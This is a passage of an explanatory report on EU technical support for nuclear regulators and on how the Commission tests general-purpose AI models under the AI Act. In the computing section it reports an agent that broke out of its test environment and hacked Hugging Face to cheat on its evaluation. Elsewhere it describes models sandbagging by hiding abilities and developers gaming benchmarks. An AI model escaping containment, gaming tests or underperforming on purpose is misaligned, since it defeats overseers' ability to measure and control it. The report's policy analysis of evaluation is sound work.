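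The main products are studies of a single subject, often based on 200 or more events. For a 2012 study of external hazards, the analysts sorted 230 events by cause, including floods, lightning, extreme weather and fouled cooling-water intakes. Another covered emergency diesel generators between 1990 and 2010. Power stations have several in case one fails, so the analysts looked especially for causes that could disable all of them at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. The JRC had completed 14 studies by 2014. Staff also screened about 100 newly reported events each quarter and chose five or six for a bulletin. They still run a week-long course every year on finding the root causes of accidents.

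The regulators ask for these studies, but neither they nor the operators have to act on them. In a study of containment systems, the Joint Research Centre writes that "it is hoped" the findings will help. A regulator can make a recommendation binding on the operator by turning it into a national requirement.

Some of the expertise originally comes from the member states. France's IRSN and Germany's GRS, both technical support organisations, contributed to the base report for one of the JRC's studies, and the JRC commissioned its study of emergency cooling systems under a service contract. The clearinghouse therefore partly serves to pass knowledge from the largest national organisations to regulators in countries like Lithuania and Slovenia. It is probably the JRC service that regulators control most directly, and it does not need a reactor or a test rig.

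### TRANSURANUS and the independent check

When an operator wants to use a new type of fuel, the manufacturer normally calculates how the rods will behave and submits the results. The regulator's experts can check the calculation by repeating it with a different code. They look at quantities with a safety limit, such as the gas pressure inside the rod or the thickness of the oxide layer on its casing. If the two codes give different results, someone has to explain why.

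Regulators can use TRANSURANUS, the JRC's fuel code. Its user network has more than 50 member organisations, including regulators, support organisations, companies and universities, according to the JRC's *TRANSURANUS nuclear fuel performance code*. Most members of ETSON, the network of technical support organisations, have adopted the code, and the JRC trains about 20 people a year to use it. Users need a licence from the JRC, and regulators remain responsible for any results they rely on.

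The JRC has been particularly useful for Russian-designed VVER reactors. In 2001 Western computer codes could not properly represent the niobium alloy in VVER fuel casings. A Euratom project described by CORDIS added models of how this alloy oxidises, deforms and fails, partly to help check whether fuel met licensing criteria. The JRC later added more models to support an alternative to Russian fuel for the smaller VVER-440 reactors.

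Ukraine's switch from Russian to American fuel shows what such a check involves. In 2005 the operator loaded six Westinghouse trial assemblies into a reactor at the South Ukraine plant, and later a batch of 42. For years several Ukrainian reactors ran on both kinds of fuel at once, although parts of the assemblies differed by 36 per cent in resistance to water flow. *Support of Ukrainian Regulatory Authority in Licensing Process* (Ovdiienko, Dybach and colleagues, 2018) describes how the regulator's support organisation repeated the applicant's calculations.

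Its staff traced the power history of each fuel rod, added a margin of 20 per cent, and concentrated on the rods with the highest power or the longest use. In one comparison they calculated the relative power of all 163 assemblies in the core, and their results differed from those of Westinghouse's code by no more than 0.03. They also found that the application contained no direct calculation of how the new fuel would affect the neutron dose to the reactor vessel, so they did one themselves and found that the dose would build up 5 to 7 per cent more slowly.

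Ovdiienko and colleagues do not name the fuel code that produced their results. It may have been TRANSURANUS. Either way, Ukrainian experts did the review and the Ukrainian regulator made the decision.

### Inspection rules, hot cells and open laboratories

After the PISC trials at Ispra, European operators and the JRC founded ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, in 1992. Its method combines practical trials with a technical justification. In this document, the inspection team uses physics, earlier measurements and computer models to argue that its procedure will find the cracks that matter. With a good justification, the team needs fewer expensive test blocks. American practice relies more on blind trials.

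The JRC ran ENIQ mainly for the operators, but the network also gave regulators a common method they could demand or accept. Many European countries built their qualification rules around the method, though it is binding only where national rules require it. Few other JRC activities have had as much practical effect on reactor inspection. In the 2010s ENIQ moved into NUGENIA, an association of nuclear companies and research organisations, so the JRC no longer runs it.

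The laboratories at Karlsruhe mostly serve researchers and the owners of nuclear material. Joint Research Centre staff examine samples in 24 hot cells there, then return them to their owners. An operator, a research institute or an international project can ask for this work, and a regulator may see the results later in a safety case. The JRC also opens some of its laboratories to outside scientists, who apply with a proposal. They can study uranium, plutonium and similar elements at Karlsruhe, measure nuclear data at Geel, and test structural materials at Petten. This access is close to the lending of Community equipment described in Article 6(c) of the treaty, but most of the results are publications and data, which do not bind regulators.

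### Stress tests and peer reviews

After Fukushima, Europe's governments asked for "stress tests" of their nuclear power stations. Operators calculated how their plants would cope with earthquakes, floods and a complete loss of power or cooling. National regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. ENSREG, a group in which the national regulators meet the Commission, organised the exercise, and JRC specialists supported the Commission's part in it. During the accident itself, the clearinghouse had sent member states daily technical updates. The reviews identified improvements for many plants, and each country decided how to carry them out.

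The 2014 directive made a narrower version permanent. At least every six years, the states choose one technical subject, assess their own installations and invite the other states to comment. The Commission takes part as an observer. Each state then writes its own action plan. The preamble advises against using the summary report to rank installations.

According to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*, 19 countries took part in the first review, which ran from 2016 to 2018, dealt with ageing reactors and produced more than 2,300 questions. It covered research reactors as well as power stations, so the JRC's own HFR was within its scope. ENSREG asked WENRA, an association of western European regulators, for technical support. The second review, on fire protection, ran from 2021 to 2025, and the third is due between 2027 and 2031.

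The JRC does this work mainly for the Commission's energy department. JRC staff advise the department on the directive, contribute to technical discussions in ENSREG and join international missions that review national regulators. They can also respond quickly in an emergency. Ukraine has used DAPHNE, a JRC tool for predicting the effects of a nuclear accident, to assess the wartime risks to its power stations, according to the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the 2021-2025 Euratom research and training programme* (2025).

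### What regulators get at home

Regulators in the larger nuclear countries have long had far more support at home than the JRC could give them. France's IRSN, which merged with the French regulator in January 2025, had about 1,700 employees, whose work covered radiation protection as well as reactor safety. It reviewed each plant's safety case and had its own experimental programmes. One of these used CABRI, a reactor at Cadarache run by the French atomic energy commission, to study how fuel rods behave in a sudden power surge.

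GRS, which advises the German government, is much smaller. It develops the accident code ATHLET, whose predecessor, DRUFAN, was among the codes that LOBI was meant to help validate. Bel V, a subsidiary of the Belgian regulator, has fewer than 100 staff. Its experts carry out inspections for the regulator and review documents.

These organisations see the confidential file on a particular reactor and have to give an opinion by a deadline. The JRC normally works on general questions for many countries at once. It would struggle to take over the work on particular reactors, because an adviser needs to know the plant's history, the national rules and often the language of the documents.

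The JRC is more useful to regulators in countries with few nuclear experts. A small country may struggle to find a specialist who does not also work for the operator, and the 2014 directive's preamble calls for arrangements to prevent such conflicts of interest among regulators' advisers. A computer code from Karlsruhe or a course at Petten helps these regulators, though the code is less useful to a regulator with no one who can run it.

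### Whether a JRC test has ever decided a licence

No published licensing decision is known to have depended on a test by the JRC. The closest case is the graphite testing at Petten for Hunterston B, but EDF ordered that work, NRG carried it out, and Euratom only owned the reactor.

The lack of a known case is only moderately strong evidence that none exists. Many regulators publish little of their technical reasoning, and some redact what they do publish. Licensing decisions also rest on many documents, so a single experiment rarely determines the outcome, whoever performs it. However, the JRC has good reason to publicise such a case. It states that TRANSURANUS is "used in fuel licensing and regulatory review processes" but doesn't name a licence that depended on it.

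The Joint Research Centre's tests have more plausibly influenced licensing at an earlier stage. Measurements from LOBI helped to check accident codes that applicants and regulators used for years afterwards, and the PISC results supported stricter inspection rules. Tests can affect many licensing decisions in this way without being cited in any of them.

### What outside evaluators thought

The most useful outside evaluation of the JRC's nuclear work is *Interim Evaluation of the Direct Actions* (2017). Poncelet, Ahnert Iglesias and colleagues visited the four nuclear sites and concluded that the JRC had performed well. More than 15 per cent of its nuclear publications were among the 10 per cent most cited in the field, a share about 50 per cent above the world average. The citation figures are good evidence of scientific quality, but they do not show whether regulators used the work.

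Their criticisms concerned management and strategy:

- The JRC should prepare proof of its cost-effectiveness for future evaluations.
- Its strategy for 2030 had almost nothing to say about the future of nuclear work, which took up about 30 per cent of its resources.
- The Commission should manage the JRC's research and the research it funds elsewhere much more closely together.

The panel also wanted the JRC to speak publicly for the EU on technical nuclear questions. The panel's chairman headed FORATOM, the European nuclear industry's lobby, and its other members came from nuclear research, international nuclear agencies and a national research office. They knew the subject well but were unlikely to ask whether Europe needed less nuclear research.

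The European Commission (2017) published its report on the programme together with a proposal to extend the programme by two years. In the programme that began in 2021, the Commission acted on the call for closer integration by giving both kinds of research common objectives. The law required separate evaluations in 2017, but the Commission evaluated both kinds together in 2025, though their budgets remain separate.

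Cost-effectiveness is harder to settle. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Ex-post evaluation of the Euratom Research and Training Programme 2014-2020* (2024) that its picture of the results is partial, because almost a third of the funded projects were due to finish in 2024 or 2025. This explains gaps in the evidence on outside projects better than any gaps in the evidence on the JRC's own work. The Commission still concludes that the JRC's long experience complemented national research and helped to preserve nuclear skills across the Community.

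### Money and staff to 2027, and the next programme

The JRC's Euratom research budget has hardly changed in cash terms since 2014. For 2021 to 2025 it was about €530 million, or 38.5 per cent of the European Commission's total of €1.38 billion.

| Programme | JRC research (million euros) | Average per year (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 559 | 112 |
| 2021–2025 | about 531 | 106 |
| 2026–2027 | 230.5 | 115 |

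Consumer prices in the EU have risen by about a third since the middle of the first period, so the current budget buys roughly a quarter less than the same amount would have bought then.

Most of the money pays for people and buildings. Of the €426 million for 2021 to 2024, staff took a little over 63 per cent, building maintenance 29 per cent and the operating costs of scientific work 8 per cent. Staff therefore cost about €67 million a year, enough for roughly 500 people if the average post costs €130,000. The operating costs of the science come to

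$$\frac{€426\ \text{million} \times 0.08}{4} \approx €8.5\ \text{million a year}$$

This is not much more than the €6.7 million a year that the Netherlands and France contribute to the HFR. The researchers' salaries also count as spending on science, but the JRC has little left over for a large new experiment and would need a partner or a customer to pay for one.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed the next research programme as part of its plans for the EU's 2028–2034 budget. The treaty limits research programmes to five years, so this one can run only until 2032, and 2033 and 2034 will need a further decision. The programmes that began in 2014 and 2021 each needed a two-year extension for the same reason. The amounts depend on negotiations over the EU's seven-year budget, which were still open in June 2026. Both the research programme and the seven-year budget need the agreement of every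 government, including those that have given up nuclear power.

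## How the European Union tests AI models, from 2023 to 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been the regulator of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It can test a model with its own staff, order the company to give it access, and fine the company for refusing. The Commission deals with AI developers directly, without going through a national authority. It cannot license a nuclear reactor, however, and at Petten the Dutch regulator acts between Euratom and the operator.

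The Commission already had some practice in examining companies' software, because it had been supervising large online platforms since 2023 with technical help from the JRC.

### The JRC's centre for inspecting algorithms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Many of these risks come from recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees next. The Commission supervises these companies and needed people who could check their assessments, so in April 2023 it launched the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) inside the JRC.

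ECAT has its main site in Seville and more staff in Brussels and Ispra, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022). The Commission planned for 30 experts and had hired ten by the time the DSA came into force, Innovation Origins reported. ECAT's staff inspect algorithms for DSA cases, run technical tests to find out how the algorithms work, and advise on access to platforms' data, according to the European Commission's *About ECAT* (2026). They also study the long-term effects of recommender systems on society.

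Researchers often test a recommender system with dummy accounts. They might create two accounts with the same age and location, linger on videos about dieting with only one, and record how the recommendations diverge. The comparison shows what the system does but not why. To find out why, they need the company's documents, data or code, which companies rarely hand over voluntarily.

In January 2025, the Commission used its powers under the DSA to ask the social network X for internal documents about its recommender system and for access to technical interfaces, so that it could examine how posts spread. ECAT has no such powers of its own. It carries out inspections "whenever required by the Commission", according to a Commission statement at the centre's launch, quoted in IAPP's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023). The Commission does not name any of these inspections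 in its description of the centre, so outsiders can hardly judge how much ECAT's tests have contributed to particular cases.

ECAT's role resembles that of a nuclear regulator's technical support organisation. Unlike the JRC's nuclear staff, however, ECAT works for a regulator in its own institution.

ECAT's mandate is platforms, and the AI Act gives it no part in the Commission's evaluations of AI models. But JRC researchers have studied how to test such models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 100 studies of the weaknesses of AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It reports poor documentation, test questions that had leaked into training data, and developers who gamed the results. It also criticises testing a model only once, on text alone, even though people use it together with other software.

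### What the AI Act provides

The AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm. It presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Article 55 requires the companies that develop these models, called providers, to test each model first, including by attacking its safeguards, and to reduce the risks they find. Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to do this, though Meta has not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

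The AI company is primarily responsible for safety, much as the licence holder is at a reactor. Unlike the licence holder, who needs the regulator's permission to start up a reactor, the company can release a model without asking the Commission. The Commission's tests are a check on the company's own tests and would usually come after release.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 68 | A scientific panel of independent experts |
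| 84 | Union AI testing support structures |
| 90 | Alerts from the panel about models that may pose systemic risk |
| 91 | Requests for documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluations by the AI Office or by appointed experts, with access to the model |
| 93 | Requests to comply, reduce risks, or restrict or withdraw a model |
| 101 | Fines |

The scientific panel has 60 members with two-year terms. The European Commission appointed them only in June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on evaluation methods and on which models to classify as risky, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

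Article 84 comes closest to the JRC's traditional work. It requires the Commission to designate one or more testing support structures. Their tasks, taken from a 2019 law on product safety, are to test products at the request of authorities, develop new methods of analysis and give independent technical advice. The 2019 law allows the Commission to designate one of its own laboratories, so a JRC laboratory would presumably qualify. The structures would mainly serve the national authorities that police AI in products and services. No designated structure is known to have tested a general-purpose model so far.

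In the summer of 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law postpones several important requirements until December 2027, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna, but does not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models or change Article 92. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also enforces the Act for AI systems built by the maker of their underlying model, and for AI inside the very large platforms and search engines. ECAT already examines those platforms' algorithms, so its experience may become useful in enforcing the Act there.

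### Who runs the tests

The AI Office relies on its own staff and on contractors. In July 2026 the EU's recruitment service, EPSO (2026), advertised posts for specialists who would build benchmarks, evaluate models, and investigate possible infringements. The same person could therefore help test a model and then help build the case against its provider.

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team, which does the evaluations, had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget, which would increase the office's staff by about a quarter.

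The AI Office took a long time to fill senior posts. Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) reports that the safety team had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025. The office also had no lead scientific adviser until it appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, around the time enforcement began. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* reports that his tasks include supporting the office's model evaluations.

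#### The contractors

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance worth €9,080,000, a figure given in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The tender has six lots, five of which each cover one kind of risk:

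1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
2. cyberattacks
3. loss of human control over AI
4. harmful manipulation of people
5. sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes
6. software and cloud support for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves

The CBRN lot was worth €1.8 million and the cyberattack lot €2 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post that encouraged AI safety groups to bid. If all six contracts last three years, as at least two do, the Commission will spend about €3 million a year on them, less than half of what the Netherlands and France pay towards the High Flux Reactor.

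FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the CBRN work. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors provide further expertise, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the lot on manipulation, where it will red-team models, attacking their safeguards to find weaknesses. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped prepare the code of practice, leads the sociotechnical work. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

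The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar tasks for the contractors for the five risks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what threshold its abilities become worrying. They then fit existing public tests into this framework and develop new ones that only the Commission may see. Secrecy is important because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them. The organisers of the PISC trials at Ispra had a similar reason for not telling the inspection teams where the flaws were.

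The Commission can also order more complex work, such as uplift studies. In an uplift study, two groups of people attempt the same task, and only one group may use the model. The uplift is the difference between their success rates:

$$U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}$$

In a hypothetical study with 40 people in each group, 12 succeed with the model and 8 without it. The uplift is 0.30 − 0.20, or 10 percentage points. The standard error is

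$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{40}} \approx 0.096$$

so the 95 per cent range runs from about minus 9 to plus 29 points. The study could not exclude the possibility that the model was useless. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many people, 320 in all. Each would need supervision, and for biological tasks perhaps a laboratory, so a budget of €1.8 million would not pay for many such studies.

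#### Computing

The Commission gets computing for its tests through the sixth lot, which covers software, cloud support and a method for running models on long tasks in which they use tools. No public figure is known for how much computing the AI Office has.

The EU may not need much computing hardware of its own to test AI models. When evaluators use an application programming interface (API), they send questions to the model over the internet, and the model runs on the company's machines. They would need their own machines to test a copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight AI chips of 192 gigabytes each has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, enough to run one copy. Large test campaigns need many copies at once, but keeping the weights from being stolen is probably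 the harder problem for a regulator.

The tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of the company's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Stan's report on the 36-person unit, the agent reached the internet through an unknown flaw in other software, and did so to cheat on its evaluation. Anyone who tests such agents for the Commission will need an environment that can contain them.

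### An evaluation from the first suspicion to a fine

If members of the scientific panel suspect that a newly released model could attack the control systems of electricity grids without expert help, they can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning under Article 90. The AI Office can also act without an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert, or to check whether a provider is obeying the AI Act when the information already collected is insufficient.

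The AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it tests a model, but the Board cannot veto the test. By contrast, any single member state's government can block a Euratom research programme.

The office may then choose to begin a structured dialogue with the provider, in which it asks about the provider's own tests, safeguards and other measures against the risk. A good explanation might end the matter.

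If it does not, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision has to give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, also requires the decision to specify exactly what the provider has to open. The decision may set a minimum connection speed, so that the company can't comply with a link too slow for serious testing.

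The Commission may request access to a model through an API, as well as to its source code, its weights and the servers on which it runs. It may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while the model is answering. The regulation mentions "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", but does not make this the upper limit. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, to find out whether a model can attack power grids, evaluators would probably want a version without its usual safeguards, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do.

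The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, but only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This protects the secret test questions but deprives the provider of logs it would normally use to detect a theft or a mistake.

AI Office staff can run the tests, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, pick from a standing list, or use a procurement procedure. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a provider, or has had a contract with one in the previous 12 months. These checks matter because the specialists who can test dangerous capabilities often also work for the developers.

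The provider can object to an expert's lack of independence or qualifications. The independence criteria concern ties to AI companies rather than opinions about regulation. SaferAI, a partner in the CBRN contract, was among the organisations behind a public letter that urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". The rules don't disqualify it, but a company facing a fine would probably cite the letter in an objection.

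If the tests confirm the suspicion, the Commission can ask the provider under Article 93 to reduce the risk. It can also ask the company to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. The company may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine, up to a maximum that depends on its worldwide annual turnover *T*:

$$F_{\max} = \max(€15\ \text{million},\ 0.03\,T)$$

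The percentage is the higher of the two once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses access.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents in the case, though only its outside lawyers and experts may see the confidential parts. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

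This process could take too long if a model were already helping people to attack power grids. The regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. Providers may well contest this power in court, because the Commission created it in an implementing regulation, which is supposed only to fill in the details of the Act. Without such an order, the model stays on sale while the Commission examines it, whereas the HFR stayed shut in 2024 until its deformed pipe was repaired.

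Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before their release. Article 92 does not specify when in a model's life the Commission may evaluate it, so this reading is possible, but no case has tested it.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of these providers, writes that the office had been very cooperative until then but now expects companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

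No evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, since the AI Office can use the article to check compliance only when the information it has requested is insufficient. Companies also have until 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. The office also has few staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI counted about 35 people working on enforcement, and told Soares that they should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

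The AI Office may nevertheless have tested models already. Its staff and contractors, like anyone else, can buy access to most of the leading ones without using Article 92. FAR.AI's contract includes assessments of frontier models. The Commission would need its legal powers to test an unreleased model, examine a model's internal workings or remove its safeguards.

Access may also be of limited use without agreed standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that companies still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and calls for a public classification of these choices so that outsiders can compare them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The thresholds the contractors are working out could give the AI Office its own standards,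 but a company that fails a secret test will want to know why it should accept the Commission's threshold instead of its own.

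## Proposals for AI test facilities owned by the European Union

No known plan describes in detail a laboratory that the European Union would own mainly to test AI models. A think tank has designed a European institute that would build models, at a cost of tens of billions of euros. The proposals for testing are newer, smaller and much vaguer. The Commission has promised an "EU evaluation capacity" for 2027 but has not said publicly who would own it.

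### A CERN for AI

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 because none could afford the largest machines alone. In July 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way (The Next Web, 2024). That September, a Belgian think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published a first design. CFG's *CERN for AI* argues that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can invest.

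CFG estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. That is about a third of the seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, according to an op-ed in *The Parliament Magazine*. It is also more than 3,000 times the total value of the Commission's 2025 tender for help with testing AI. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, CFG expects the institute to need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips on at most five campuses.

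CFG's *Building CERN for AI* recommends setting up the institute as a joint undertaking under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission wanted one for the High Flux Reactor in 2008, though under the Euratom Treaty. The Council can create one for AI by qualified majority, so no single government could block it. The member countries would have ultimate control, and Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join at the start. CFG hopes the institute would be accountable like an EU body and still act like a technology start-up, which may be optimistic with so many governments in charge.

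The institute would need evaluators for its own models, but it would be an awkward place to test American models because it would be competing with the companies that make them.

The Commission has so far preferred to fund a network of laboratories, under a programme called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). This is closer to the distributed institute that the EU's chief scientific advisors had suggested than to the central one that the think tank CFG proposed. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* contrasts the two proposals. In *the RAISE trilemma*, CFG warned that RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once" and called for a central hub alongside the network.

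Cost has probably become the main obstacle. In July 2026 the Commission estimated that building Europe's own frontier models would take hundreds of billions of euros, which public funds could cover only in part. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts, therefore focuses on securing access to foreign models.

### The Commission's evaluation capacity and the JRC's platform

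The most official proposal for testing is in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* of 7 July 2026. The Commission complains that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It would therefore launch a call to establish an evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity and could also cover areas such as biotechnology. The evaluators would measure what a model can do and how well the company's safeguards work.

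AI companies would use the facility. The code of practice requires them to bring in external evaluators and to pass any resulting reports to the AI Office, so the office would receive the findings without running the tests. The Commission expects the facility to start in 2027, according to a press release (European Commission, 2026). The plan includes no budget, staff numbers or legal form. The Commission intends to issue a call, so outside organisations will presumably bid to run the facility, and the EU may pay for it without owning it. No call is known to have opened by early December 2026.

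Under the same plan, the JRC and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are to provide a secure testing platform by the end of 2026, perhaps by upgrading one that the JRC already manages. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure could use it to test how well a model detects or repairs security flaws in a simulated network. They would arrange their own access to the models, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their methods. The European Commission states that the platform is not meant for checking whether models comply with the AI Act.

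In October 2026, ENISA and the JRC confirmed that they were already testing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*).

### A larger AI Office, and EU teams inside the companies

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted to enlarge the existing regulator, the AI Office. Early in 2025, he called for over 200 people to implement the EU's rules. The office then had about 85 staff, of whom some 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but has no power to regulate them, had more than 150.

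The office has grown since then, but not by much. With the posts requested for 2027 it would have 183 people, many of whom do other work. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement continues.

*Compute for Good*, a report on the EU's public supercomputers, recommends a fund that the AI Office could spend at its own discretion on computing for evaluating frontier systems. The report treats the AI Factories, the EU's existing AI computing centres, as a pilot for a CERN for AI. No official response to the proposed fund is known.

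An informal Hungarian paper of October 2026 proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join companies' work while models were still in development and testing. They would assess the risks and could slow or stop work on a model they considered dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, promoted the idea before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. The team has no known budget, size or legal form. It would probably need a new law, because the AI Act allows the Commission to keep a model off the European market but not to halt research in a Californian laboratory.

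The Commission is not known to have replied formally to Hungary. Its leaders have emphasized international work more. In September 2026 von der Leyen called for cooperation between countries on testing frontier models, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Six days later the Dutch government published a joint call for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission supported it.

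None of these proposals is known to cite Euratom, or the JRC's reactors and test rigs, as a precedent. Their usual model is CERN. The Commission's plan mentions the JRC for its current work on cybersecurity, and Euratom only in the title of a regulation.

### Independence from the companies, and access to their models

The simplest argument for public testing is that AI companies profit from favourable results. A company that hires an evaluator can choose a different one next time. Public employees do not need the company's business and can keep their test questions secret from it.

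A public laboratory would still need access to a developer's model weights, because without them it would be as easy to mislead as a private one. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on AI risks, argued that evaluators can miss systemic risks if they can only send a model questions over the internet. It cited an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an American non-profit evaluator. METR had warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that the model could have hidden an ability by deliberately doing badly. Evaluators who have the weights can investigate this, for example by training the model briefly on the task and checking whether its score rises by more than so little training could explain.

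Supporters of public testing can reply that the Commission now has the legal power to demand deep access, though a separate EU institute could use that power only if the Commission appointed the institute's staff as experts. Otherwise, the institute would have to negotiate with each company. A laboratory with its own machines can test open-weight models without permission, but only after their release, and it may lack the developer's training records.

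### A regulator that runs its own tests

A regulator that never runs tests has to judge companies' evaluations from their reports. Staff who run tests themselves are more likely to notice that a test was too easy or that the evaluators gave up too soon. This is a good reason for the AI Office to do some of the testing, even if companies and contractors do most of it.

However, the Commission would then set the threshold, run the test, decide whether a company had failed it and impose the fine. If the test was poor, the people best placed to point this out would be assessing their own work. The company's rights to answer the findings and go to court are real safeguards, as is the Commission's power to appoint outside experts, but judges are better at reviewing a procedure than at deciding whether a biology test measures anything useful. A separate institute would address the objection more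 directly, but it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

### Scarce experts and public salaries

The shortage of specialists is an argument for one strong European team. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small. If every member state built its own institute, these institutes would compete for the same people and write many of the same tests.

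In March 2025, *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared the mandates of the AI Office and the British institute, which already had some overlap. It used a four-level scale, from collaboration through coordination and communication to separation, to work out how closely the two should cooperate. Some duplication is useful, because two teams that design their tests separately can expose each other's mistakes. Tests for weapons or cyberattacks may require secret information, which governments share most readily with their own agencies. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a central team would probably still need national partners.

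It is hard to build such a team within the Commission, which hires only EU citizens, takes months to recruit, and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The British institute can pay more than normal civil service rates, and CFG wants RAISE to be independent of the Commission so that it too can offer competitive wages.

Permanent public posts have advantages too. An evaluator with a secure job has less reason to please a future employer, and an office that keeps its staff can compare new models with those it tested years earlier. Most of the more than 40 staff in the AI Office's safety unit have a technical background, according to a reply by the commissioner Henna Virkkunen in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but it is harder to say whether they are the people the office most wanted to hire.

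### Owned and rented computing

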